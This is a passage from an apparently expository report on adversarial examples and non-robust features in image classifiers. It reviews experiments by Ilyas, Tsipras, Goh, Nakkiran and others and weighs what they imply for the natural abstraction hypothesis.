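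This offers an explanation for a pattern that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed in real networks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. When they displayed the gradients as images, those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) shows a similar contrast in medical scans, where the pixels that influence a robust model form a more anatomically meaningful pattern than those that influence an ordinary one.

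The explanation also weakens the result as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The gradients become more human-like because the researchers chose a limit on changes that roughly matches what people overlook, so the network's agreement with people doesn't come from the data alone. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, an assumption built in before the data arrive.

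Robustness does not always require giving up accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the accurate and robust one.

### Many weak signals

The earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues has one strong coordinate and many weak ones. The strong coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label y with probability p, say 95%. Each weak coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε.

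If ε is at least 2η, the attacker can make the weak coordinates look exactly as they would under the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on ordinary inputs then has accuracy at most δp/(1 − p) on attacked ones. For p = 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time on attacked ones. In their setting, adversarial training gives the weak coordinates zero weight, and the resulting classifier is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

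The mathematical model describes at least one simple real task well, that of telling handwritten fives from sevens with a classifier that assigns a weight to each pixel. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, a change of up to 0.2 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 98% to 14%, and the adversarially trained one's from 94% to 76%.

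The following calculation, which is new to this report, simplifies the model of Tsipras and colleagues to show how weak signals combine. It drops the strong coordinate and keeps 10,000 independent weak ones, each drawn from N(0.05y, 1). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

1. The sign of a single coordinate matches y with probability Φ(0.05) = 0.52, barely better than a coin toss.
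2. The average of a random thousand coordinates has mean 0.05y and standard deviation 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032. Its sign matches y with probability Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94.
3. The average of all 10,000 has standard deviation 0.01, so its mean is five standard deviations from zero. Its sign is wrong about three times in ten million.
4. An attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.1 against y. Each now follows N(−0.05y, 1), and the average is five standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. Its sign is right about three times in ten million.

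The attack moves each coordinate by at most a tenth of that coordinate's standard deviation. It succeeds because the shifts all point the same way, so their sum over d coordinates grows like d, while the independent noise partly cancels and its sum grows only like √d.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the worst-case usefulness of a weighted sum of coordinates equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that depends on the attacker's limit and the size of the weights. For one coordinate in the example, this is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. For the average of all 10,000 coordinates, rescaled to variance one, it is 0.98 − 1.96 = −0.98. Averaging makes the feature about twenty times more useful and increases the penalty by the same factor.

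Attacks also transfer between classifiers in the artificial setting of Tsipras and colleagues. By symmetry, ordinary training gives every weak coordinate the same weight, so two classifiers trained on separate samples converge on nearly the same non-robust feature, an average of the weak coordinates. A shift that fools one classifier therefore fools the other.

### Redundancy compared with robustness

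The label y in the 10,000-coordinate example is nearly a natural latent. The coordinates are independent once y is known, so y meets the mediation condition exactly. Whether it meets the redundancy condition depends on what counts as a part. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* distinguishes weak redundancy, where all the parts but one are enough to determine the latent, from strong redundancy, where any single part is enough. If each coordinate is a part, y is weakly but not strongly redundant, since there is almost no information about y in a single coordinate.

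Larger parts give strong redundancy. A block of 1,000 coordinates leaves, on average, 0.21 of the original one bit of uncertainty about y. Half of the coordinates identify y 99.98% of the time and leave less than 0.001 bits. This makes y much closer to fully redundant than the coin-flip majority in Wentworth and Lorell's example. The average used to predict y from the coordinates is still non-robust, so redundancy does not by itself exclude non-robust features.

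Redundancy depends on how much signal there is in total compared with the noise, while robustness against this attacker depends on whether the signal in each coordinate is larger than the allowed shift. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| Pattern | Recoverable from many separate parts? | Survives a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of a bicycle that fills a picture | Yes | Yes |
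| A signal of 0.05 in each of 10,000 noisy coordinates | Yes | No |
| A signal of 1 in a single coordinate | No | Yes |
| A signal of 0.05 in a single, nearly noiseless coordinate | No | No |

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could correctly reply that the natural latent here is y, which is a good concept, and that only the method of reading it is fragile. But the theory says little about methods of reading. Two agents who both track y would also agree on the attacked input, and both would be wrong, because its coordinates look exactly like those of an ordinary input with the opposite label. Only someone with other evidence, such as the strong coordinate in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, could tell that the label had not changed. People looking at an altered photograph of a cat have such evidence, since they can still see the ears.

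Redundancy does protect against an attacker who can change only a few coordinates, even if each can change by any amount. The plain average still fails, because one enormous value can outweigh the other 9,999. But a majority vote on the signs of the coordinates favors the correct label by about 400 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and each altered coordinate shifts that margin by at most two votes. If an attacker alters 100 coordinates, the vote is still right about 98% of the time.

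*Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) develops a more refined method, which selects the robust coordinates and then truncates the weighted sum by discarding its extreme terms. When the coordinates are independent given the label, no classifier does better than this method in the limit of many dimensions. *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the approach beyond Gaussian noise and finds that the lowest achievable error changes abruptly at a critical number of altered coordinates. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training and gets nearly optimal results in a Gaussian setting.

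Natural latents are designed to survive an attacker who overwrites a few coordinates, because this in effect removes those coordinates, and the latent can still be recovered from the rest. If the attacker instead changes every part slightly, there is no untouched part to recover the latent from.

### When redundancy would exclude a fragile pattern

Requiring redundancy would exclude a fragile pattern confined to a few pixels if the rest of the picture gave no clue to it, but this is rarely true of a pattern that predicts the label. Suppose a faint mark in one corner matches the label 95% of the time, and the rest of the picture reveals the label. Someone who has not seen the corner can guess the mark correctly 95% of the time, with 0.29 bits of uncertainty left. Requiring redundancy excludes only the information about when the mark disagrees with the label. If the mark always matched the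 label, the two would carry the same information, and no test based on shared information could separate them.

A pattern can also fill the whole picture and affect nothing beyond it. If one camera took all the cat pictures and another took all the dog pictures, traces of each camera's sensor would predict the label, and any patch of the picture might reveal them. Whether the traces are relevant far away depends on which chunks of the world someone compares, and Wentworth notes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that people can choose the chunks. If the chunks are patches of one picture, the traces are relevant. If one chunk is the picture and another is the animal's later behaviour, the traces should be irrelevant, but only when the data include cats and dogs photographed with both cameras. Otherwise the traces still predict the species, which predicts the behaviour.

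Neither case covers a faint texture from the animal's own fur. Such a texture could span much of the picture and help predict other pictures of the same animal. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because they are spread throughout the image and "high-frequency", meaning that they vary rapidly from pixel to pixel. If many real non-robust features are like this, they resemble the 10,000 weak coordinates, and a defender of the hypothesis needs a criterion other than redundancy to exclude them.

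### What the models leave out of real images

The Gaussian models spread inputs in every direction around two centres, whereas researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. The possibility that non-robust features mislead networks on unaltered photographs matters more in that setting. *Natural Jammers* (2026) studies it by looking for photographs that a standard network gets wrong and a robust one gets right. In the 10,000-coordinate example with the strong coordinate added back, fewer than one input in three million would be of this kind, so that model can't be used to estimate how common such photographs are.

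The classifiers in these models also have a separate weight for every coordinate, while a neural network has to fit many features into a limited number of internal dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features because each feature an attacker flips adds to the loss, and because non-robust features interfere more with the other features stored in the same space. If the proposal is right, interference contributes to the loss of fragile features in neural networks, and the Gaussian models leave it out.

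Some adversarial examples may not involve predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and points out that the theory of non-robust features does not address them. Tsipras and colleagues mention a related problem: when data is limited, a pixel can correlate with the label by chance and still receive weight in training.

The most consequential simplification is the assumption that the weak coordinates have independent noise. If the noise in every pair of coordinates in the 10,000-coordinate example had a correlation of just 0.01, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and its sign would match y only 69% of the time. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far more correlated, so pixels are poor candidates for the weak coordinates. Combinations of pixels may be better candidates. Goh broke small photographs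 of trucks and frogs into uncorrelated patterns and found that no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. The finely detailed patterns were fragile but predicted little. However, adding up the fragile patterns, each with the sign that favoured the correct label, produced a useful, non-robust feature.

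## Experiments that train models on non-robust features alone

Goh made his non-robust feature by hand from simple patterns in photographs of trucks and frogs. A trained network might never learn such a feature, or might give it little weight. The claim that networks rely on fragile, predictive patterns comes from experiments that Ilyas and colleagues ran in 2019. They could not remove features from a network directly, so they altered the training pictures, trained new networks on them and tested those networks on ordinary photographs.

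The experiments used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet has larger pictures of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, cats, crabs and insects. The baseline networks were ResNet-50s, a standard design with 50 layers.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's limit was usually 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a picture, alters each by about 0.009, a little over two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

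### The robustified training set

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the non-robust features out of the training set and keep the robust ones:

1. They adversarially trained a network, so that it relied mainly on robust features. They treated the activity in its penultimate layer, just before the final weighted sum, as the list of features it used.
2. For each training picture, say of a frog, they picked another training picture at random, say of a truck.
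3. They adjusted the pixels of the truck picture in 1,000 small steps, until the penultimate layer responded to it much as it responded to the frog.
4. They labelled the result "frog" and added it to the new training set.

Because the starting picture is random, any features in it that the adversarially trained network ignores should be unrelated to the label "frog". This holds only if adjusting the picture does not change those features, which Ilyas and colleagues assume but could not check.

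They then trained a new network on this robustified set without adversarial attacks. They built a control set by the same steps, but with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, first unaltered and then under attack.

| Training method and data | Unaltered | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
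| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

A network trained normally on the robustified images still classified almost half of its test images correctly under the weaker attack, while one trained the same way on the original images nearly always failed. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. Stronger attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not change the result much. Training a different architecture on the robustified images also gave a similar result, so the images did not just encode the first network's weights.

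The pictures in the control set mostly still look like their random starting points, so a person would think the labels were wrong, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly. This result doesn't isolate the effect of non-robust features, because step 3 doesn't limit how far a picture may move from its starting point.

The robustified set doesn't separate the two kinds of feature as neatly as the 2019 results suggested. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, which repeated the experiment in 2026, measured attacks by the largest change to any single pixel value. Its network reached 84.5% on unaltered photographs and 42.2% when each value could change by 3/255. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. (The larger limit is a severe test, since the total change can be more than three times the 0.5 that Ilyas and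 colleagues allowed.)

To find out why, the researchers checked whether attacks on the new network also changed the answers of four more networks trained the same way from different random starting weights. At 8/255, fewer than one successful attack in ten left those answers nearly unchanged. The attacks therefore exploited features that the networks shared, which means non-robust features had come back. The researchers then used the new network to build a second robustified set, and its pictures looked like their random starting points, as in the 2019 control set.

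The researchers conclude that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so a network trained on robust features can break them down into non-robust features again. Filtering the data may therefore not be enough to recover human-like concepts, because the same images can support either kind of feature, depending on how the network processes them.

### A dog labelled "cat"

The second pair of experiments reverses the first. Here Ilyas and colleagues tried to make non-robust features the only useful guide to the label. A photograph of a dog goes through the procedure like this:

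1. The researchers train an ordinary network on the original pictures. It labels the photograph "dog", and both the visible features (ears, muzzle) and the fragile ones point to "dog".
2. They choose "cat" as the target and nudge the pixels 100 times in the direction that lowers the network's loss for "cat", while keeping the total change within the limit. The network now answers "cat", but a person still sees the dog.
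3. They label the altered picture "cat", and treat every other training picture the same way.
4. They train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. They test it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new network trains only on images whose labels look wrong to a person. It can correctly classify a test photograph of a cat only if something it learned from altered pictures of dogs, trucks and frogs labeled "cat" is also present in real photographs of cats.

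Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors explain the reasoning in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), their reply to commentaries on the paper. If an attack merely exploited the first network's oversensitivity to a pattern that had no connection with cats in real photographs, the new network would learn that pattern, which would be useless in the test. Good test accuracy therefore means that the attack changed something that helps identify cats.

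The two versions of the training set differed in how the researchers chose the target label. In one, they drew it at random from all the categories, including the correct one, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures kept their own label. Pictures that looked like dogs were then equally common under every label, so a dog's ears and muzzle gave no information about the picture's label.

In the other version, the new label was always the next category on the list. Restricted ImageNet's list begins with dog, cat and frog, so every dog was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "frog". This permuted set is the stricter test because visible features predict its labels very well but predict the wrong labels for real photographs. A network that learned those features would label real dogs "cat" and score close to zero. To score well, it has to use the small pixel changes and ignore the visible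 animal.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those from Restricted ImageNet, where the "dog" category combines 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in use. If the test photographs keep those proportions, 58% of them show dogs, and a network could reach 58% accuracy by recognising only dogs. It could not do so by always answering "cat", the most common label in the permuted set, but the 64.4% accuracy may still reflect success on dogs more than success across all nine categories.

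On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the permuted-set network against the shifted labels, which it would predict if it had learned the visible features. It matched the correct label on 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted one on 16.2%. They then rebuilt the permuted set using attacks on an adversarially trained network, which should have few fragile features. A network trained on this new set matched the correct label on 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted one on 65.5%. This is good evidence that the first network's accuracy came from the pixel changes computed from an ordinary network.

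The accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the particular test photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers, the random-target network scored 55% and the permuted-target network 44%. On CIFAR-10, the 2026 replication obtained 62.0% with random targets, almost the same as the original, and 33.4% with permuted targets, ten points lower than the original but still far above chance.

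Engstrom and his co-authors infer that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. This inference goes slightly beyond their results. The attack in step 2 keeps altering the image until the first network assigns the target class a high probability, which probably makes the fragile "cat" pattern stronger than in a typical photograph of a cat. A network that relies on the strengthened pattern when trained on the permuted set might give that pattern less weight when trained on ordinary pictures.

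A reviewer of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues asked how much the result depended on the size of the allowed change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* partly answers this for the random-target design. Doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy slightly on some collections of scans and lowered it by more on others, but accuracy stayed well above chance.

### Robust feature leakage

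In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured a weakness of the random-target set. An attack too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly towards the new label, and a new network may learn from that shift.

Engstrom and his co-authors illustrate the problem using a feature f that is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and that the attack can move by 0.1. With random targets, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats, and f rises to 1.1 on those. The other half show dogs, and f rises to −0.9. The average of f is therefore 0.1 under the label "cat" and, similarly, −0.1 under "dog". A simple classifier trained on this data gives f a small weight in the correct direction. On unaltered photographs f is again +1 or −1, so this small weight is enough for the classifier to get every picture right without any non-robust feature.

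If the labels are swapped instead, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, and f averages −0.9. The classifier learns f with the wrong sign and gets every real photograph wrong. Robust features in the permuted set therefore lower the test score, and a leak of 0.1 is much too small to reverse this.

Goh tested for leakage on CIFAR-10 with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. Since each one is just a weighted sum of pixels, he could calculate exactly how far an attacker could move it, and he certified the features as robust to changes of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on these features alone:

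- With the random-target set, it reached 23.5% on the ordinary test photographs.
- With the permuted set, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

Goh describes the first figure as 23.5% out of 88%, but 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, leakage can account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because the features of a robust deep network might show more leakage. But the attacks used to build the dataset could be twice as large as the changes his features were certified to withstand, so some of those features may not count as robust by the experiment's standard.

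When Ilyas and colleagues built the random-target set from an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on it still scored 25.2%, and it had scored higher earlier in training. That set should contain few non-robust features, so leaked robust features are the obvious explanation here too.

Engstrom and his co-authors accepted Goh's finding and replied that leakage was one of the main reasons they had made the permuted set. Goh agreed that the permuted result was more reliable, and thought it plausible that non-robust features accounted for most of its accuracy. The permuted set's 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the higher figure of 63.3%.

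Later researchers have not always separated the two. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports that networks trained on altered medical images with random targets scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment had no permuted version. The pneumonia task has only two categories, like the cats and dogs in the example, so leakage could explain a good part of its score.

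*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) applies a version of Goh's check to attacks that add the same pattern to many pictures. A linear classifier using the features of a robust deep network reached 22.3% accuracy, and classifiers using the features of ordinary networks did better. Leakage again explained only part of the result.

### Mixed features and superposition

The definition of a non-robust feature also includes blends of a robust feature and a fragile, useless one. Goh was surprised that the experiment with the permuted set could distinguish these blends from his sums of weak, fragile patterns, because no concise definition does. He left finding such a definition as an open problem.

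Engstrom and his co-authors explain that an attack on the blended feature flips only its fragile, useless part. The robust part still shows a dog under the label "cat", so a new network trained on these images should learn to associate dogs with that label and fail on real photographs. The networks in the experiment did not fail, so they must have learned fragile features that were useful on their own.

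This argument is convincing if the new network can use the two parts separately. Suppose instead that it can respond only to their sum. The robust part is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the junk part averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. The attack on a dog raises the junk part to +3, so the sum is +2 and the label is "cat". The network therefore learns to label positive sums "cat". The sum is positive for 84% of unaltered cat photographs, so the network does well in the test even though the only thing it has learned about cats is the robust feature.

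Superposition is one reason to think that networks mix features in this way. When features overlap, an attack can activate one feature through the others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this overlap may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 internal units. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap.

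The overlap could not be controlled directly in ResNet-18, a real image classifier. But the internal activity of adversarially trained versions was easier to reconstruct from a small number of components, which suggests that those versions had less overlap.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on the relabelled pictures works because attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". If so, the attack on the dog picture indirectly activates features that belong to cats, perhaps including some that people would recognise. That would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis better than if the attack relied on patterns alien to people.

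They make this suggestion only in a table entry and did not test it on the relabelled sets. It also assumes that the new network, which starts from random weights, would develop nearly the same overlaps as the first one. Otherwise, the indirect route would not lead to "cat". Until someone tests this, the simpler reading by Ilyas and colleagues is better supported, but the permuted set doesn't rule out the alternative.

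### Other networks, and people

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether shared non-robust features explain why attacks transfer between models. They trained five architectures on the permuted set, which they had built by attacking a ResNet-50. They also trained the same five architectures on the original pictures and counted how often attacks computed against the ResNet-50 fooled these models. The architectures that learned more from the permuted set were fooled more often. The pattern held when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

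Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that a network trained on the relabelled pictures might be learning by distillation, which means copying what the first network has learned. Engstrom and his co-authors replied that it cannot be copying weights, because the architectures differ, but that they believe it does copy features. That is fair, but copying is weaker than convergence, since the first network had already picked out the patterns and strengthened them. The transfer test complements this experiment because its networks had seen only ordinary photographs. If an attack on the ResNet-50 also fools them, they probably found some of the same patterns independently.

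Five architectures are a small sample, and the differences between their results matter as much as the trend. If the data alone determined which non-robust features a network learns, all five should have done about equally well. The replies to the commentaries explicitly allow for features that only certain architectures can learn, which fits the comparison with convergent evolution. All five architectures were neural networks trained to predict the same labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about a learner with a different goal.

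The commentaries also included evidence that doesn't depend on a first network. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained models on only the high-frequency detail of each picture, and the models still learned to classify. That detail looks meaningless to people, so the result supports the claim that photographs contain predictive patterns that people overlook, although it doesn't show that attacks exploit those same patterns.

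A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could cite the biomedical study's tests on images with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and compression. The accuracy of networks trained on relabelled pictures fell to only slightly above chance on four of the five collections. On the tissue slides, ordinary networks dropped from 88.6% to 24.9%, and adversarially trained ones from 76.1% to 45.8%. Wentworth's abstractions are summaries of what survives noise, and the non-robust features apparently survive rather little of it. However, the tests used only artificial damage on very small images, and the gap might have been narrower if the networks had been trained on damaged images.

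No one tested whether people could learn the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans because the pixel changes are tiny and a person looking at the altered dog still sees a dog. This is good evidence that people don't notice the change, but not that they could never learn to use it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* leaves open whether human perception isn't sharp enough or people can't grasp patterns of this kind. If the only obstacle is sharpness, a person who saw the patterns magnified might learn them from examples, much as people formed the concept of a bacterium once they had microscopes.

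## Experiments on whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the model

The relabelling experiments showed that photographs contain faint, fragile patterns that predict the label, but they did not show why networks use them. Perhaps any good learner would learn the patterns because they are in the data. They may instead be useful only to networks trained in a particular way, or result from how a network stores what it has learned. If the patterns depend on the learner, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can treat them as quirks of a certain kind of classifier, but if every learner would find them, they look like natural abstractions that people lack.

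### Learners that never see a label

The networks in the relabelling experiments were all supervised, meaning they learned by predicting labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether other kinds of learner could use the same patterns. They consider usefulness for classification a weak test, because a network will also learn to rely on a meaningless mark planted in the training pictures. They argue that a feature that captures something about what a picture shows should help with other tasks as well.

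They compared four learning paradigms, of which only supervised classification uses labels:

- Supervised classification trains a network to predict the label.
- Contrastive learning makes altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to represent the copies alike.
- Masked-image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
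- Diffusion adds random noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

They built one training set of robust features and one of non-robust features for each of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (which has 200 categories). The robust set was robustified like that of Ilyas and colleagues. For the non-robust set, they used an ordinary network instead of an adversarially trained one and limited the total change to 0.5, so a person would still see a truck in a picture labelled "frog".

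They scored each combination of paradigm and training set as follows:

1. Train a network on the set using the paradigm's own task.
2. Freeze the network, then train a linear classifier to predict the set's labels from the network's representations.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test photographs.
4. Divide by the accuracy that the same paradigm reaches after training on the original pictures.

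The result is the relative usefulness of the features for that paradigm. Dividing prevents distortion from paradigms that do poorly even on the original pictures. Li and colleagues then take the lowest of the four scores, reasoning that a truly useful feature should work for every paradigm.

| Features in the training set | CIFAR-10, worst paradigm | Tiny-ImageNet, worst paradigm | Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive |
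|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.775 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 | 0.645 | 0.141 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues give 0.134 as the worst non-robust score on Tiny-ImageNet, but their contrastive score is lower, at 0.074, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The gap between robust and non-robust features is large either way, and they conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one paradigm.

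Their description of the features as "largely useless" to other paradigms is too strong. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.433 for contrastive learning. In another of their tests, a contrastive network trained on the original pictures was 78.5% accurate, so 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing is 0.5% accurate, even a score of 0.074 is better than guessing if a contrastive network trained on the original pictures classifies more than about 7% of the test pictures correctly.

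The design also puts learners without labels at a disadvantage. The picture labelled "frog" still shows a truck, and a supervised network learns from the labels that the truck is irrelevant. A contrastive network trains without labels, so it will probably represent the truck and may discard the faint frog pattern before the linear classifier is trained. A low score therefore suggests that learners without labels tend not to represent the pattern when the picture also shows a visible object. It doesn't show that the pattern lacks information about frogs. The result is still relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns what learners represent.

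The training tasks may explain this result. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore whatever cropping and recolouring change, and a diffusion network is trained on noisy images. Both are likely to make faint patterns harder to learn. If this explanation is right, the result fits Wentworth's idea that abstractions are what survives noise, although the noise here comes from the researchers rather than from the world.

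### Features taken from other paradigms

Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust features from supervised networks, which may explain why supervised learners made the best use of them. They addressed this in an appendix by extracting features from each of the other paradigms. In the main version, they started from random noise, which removes the problem of the visible truck. They adjusted the noise until a contrastive network represented it much like a real picture, or until a masked-image or diffusion network, given the noise to restore, produced something close to the real picture. They then trained all four kinds of learner on the resulting images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

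| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked-image network | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion network | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

The contrastive features are the best evidence for paradigm-specific shortcuts. A contrastive learner reached 60.0% with them, but a supervised learner with the same basic architecture reached only 18.7%, even though it had labels and no visible object competed with the features. The masked-image features provide almost no evidence, because they were about as useful to a contrastive learner as to a masked-image one. The evidence from the diffusion features falls in between, and the comparison is less clean because the diffusion and masked-image networks also differ from the others in architecture.

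The objection therefore explains some of the supervised learners' advantage in the main experiment, but not the general failure of non-robust features to carry over. Showing that the failure is complete would take more evidence, because Li and colleagues used common default settings for each paradigm and deliberately did not tune them.

### Attacks between paradigms

If each paradigm has its own non-robust features, an attack on a network from one paradigm should rarely fool a network from another. Li and colleagues tested this prediction after attaching linear classifiers to the networks. Attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) but poorly between paradigms, even from a supervised ResNet-50 to a contrastive ResNet-50.

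This is a problem for Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks transfer because the patterns are in the data. Supervised and contrastive networks train on the same photographs, so the training task, as well as the data, must affect which patterns a network relies on.

However, some of the barrier comes from how the attacker measures success. Li and colleagues began with a contrastive network that classified 78.5% of pictures correctly. An attack designed to raise the contrastive loss lowered this only to 70.3%. The same attack without the cropped and recoloured copies and the extra layer used in contrastive training lowered it to 59.8%. An attack that pushed the picture's representation as far as possible from its starting point lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and one that targeted the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between paradigms is not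 absolute.

*Natural Jammers* also points out that Li and colleagues studied only deliberately altered pictures. Their results don't show how much each paradigm relies on fragile patterns when it classifies ordinary photographs.

If their conclusion is right, it weakens premise 3 of the argument from non-robust features, that separately trained models learn many of the same invisible features. The premise would hold among supervised classifiers but not among learners in general. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could then say that fragile features are not natural abstractions, because they don't appear across the "wide variety" of systems that the hypothesis requires. The defender would still have to accept that supervised classifiers may have many internal concepts that other learners lack.

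Li and colleagues also found that the robust training sets did not produce robust networks. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, accuracy was 3.5% for the supervised network, 2.7% for the masked-image one and 0.2% for the contrastive one. Removing fragile patterns from the data did not remove the vulnerability, so at least part of it must arise in the networks.

### Adversarial examples without a predictive feature

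An attack that makes a model classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Blue is then a predictive feature that has leaked into the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks to avoid such leaks.

He trained one network to attack and ten more with the same architecture but different random starting weights. At each step he adjusted the pixels so that the first network moved towards "plane" while the other ten kept answering "dog". In symbols, the attack minimises

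L(f, x, plane) + average of L(fᵢ, x, dog),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. Anything that all the networks treat as a sign of a plane makes the second term worse, so the attack has to find a weakness peculiar to f.

With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, ordinary attacks fooled the first network 99.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attacks fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with permuted targets. A network trained on ordinary attacks classified 23.7% of real photographs correctly, while one trained on his attacks classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label matching the visible object in 75.9% of cases. The new network therefore learned nothing useful about the target categories from his attacks.

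Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture is black or white with slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures. It was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test picture. He argues that fitting the wrong labels forces the network's answers to change steeply between neighbouring pictures.

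Nakkiran calls such weaknesses bugs. He concludes that bugs and predictive fragile features both exist, and that standard attacks mostly find features. Ordinary attacks transfer between networks, and new networks trained on the adversarial examples learn something about real photographs. If all adversarial examples were bugs, we would expect each attack to work on only one network. The natural abstraction hypothesis would then have little to explain, because the networks would contain errors rather than foreign concepts.

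Ilyas and his co-authors accepted that such bugs exist. They replied that Nakkiran's result strengthened the link between transfer and learning, since his attacks did not transfer between models, and models trained on them did not learn features that generalized.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimated how common the two kinds are by applying its check with four other networks to successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It counted an attack as a bug if the other networks' answers hardly changed. With very small pixel changes, a sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs. Beyond a certain size, most attacks changed the other networks' answers too. Adversarial training protected against bugs that used small pixel changes, and manipulating the features that the adversarially trained networks shared required much larger changes (up to 32/255).

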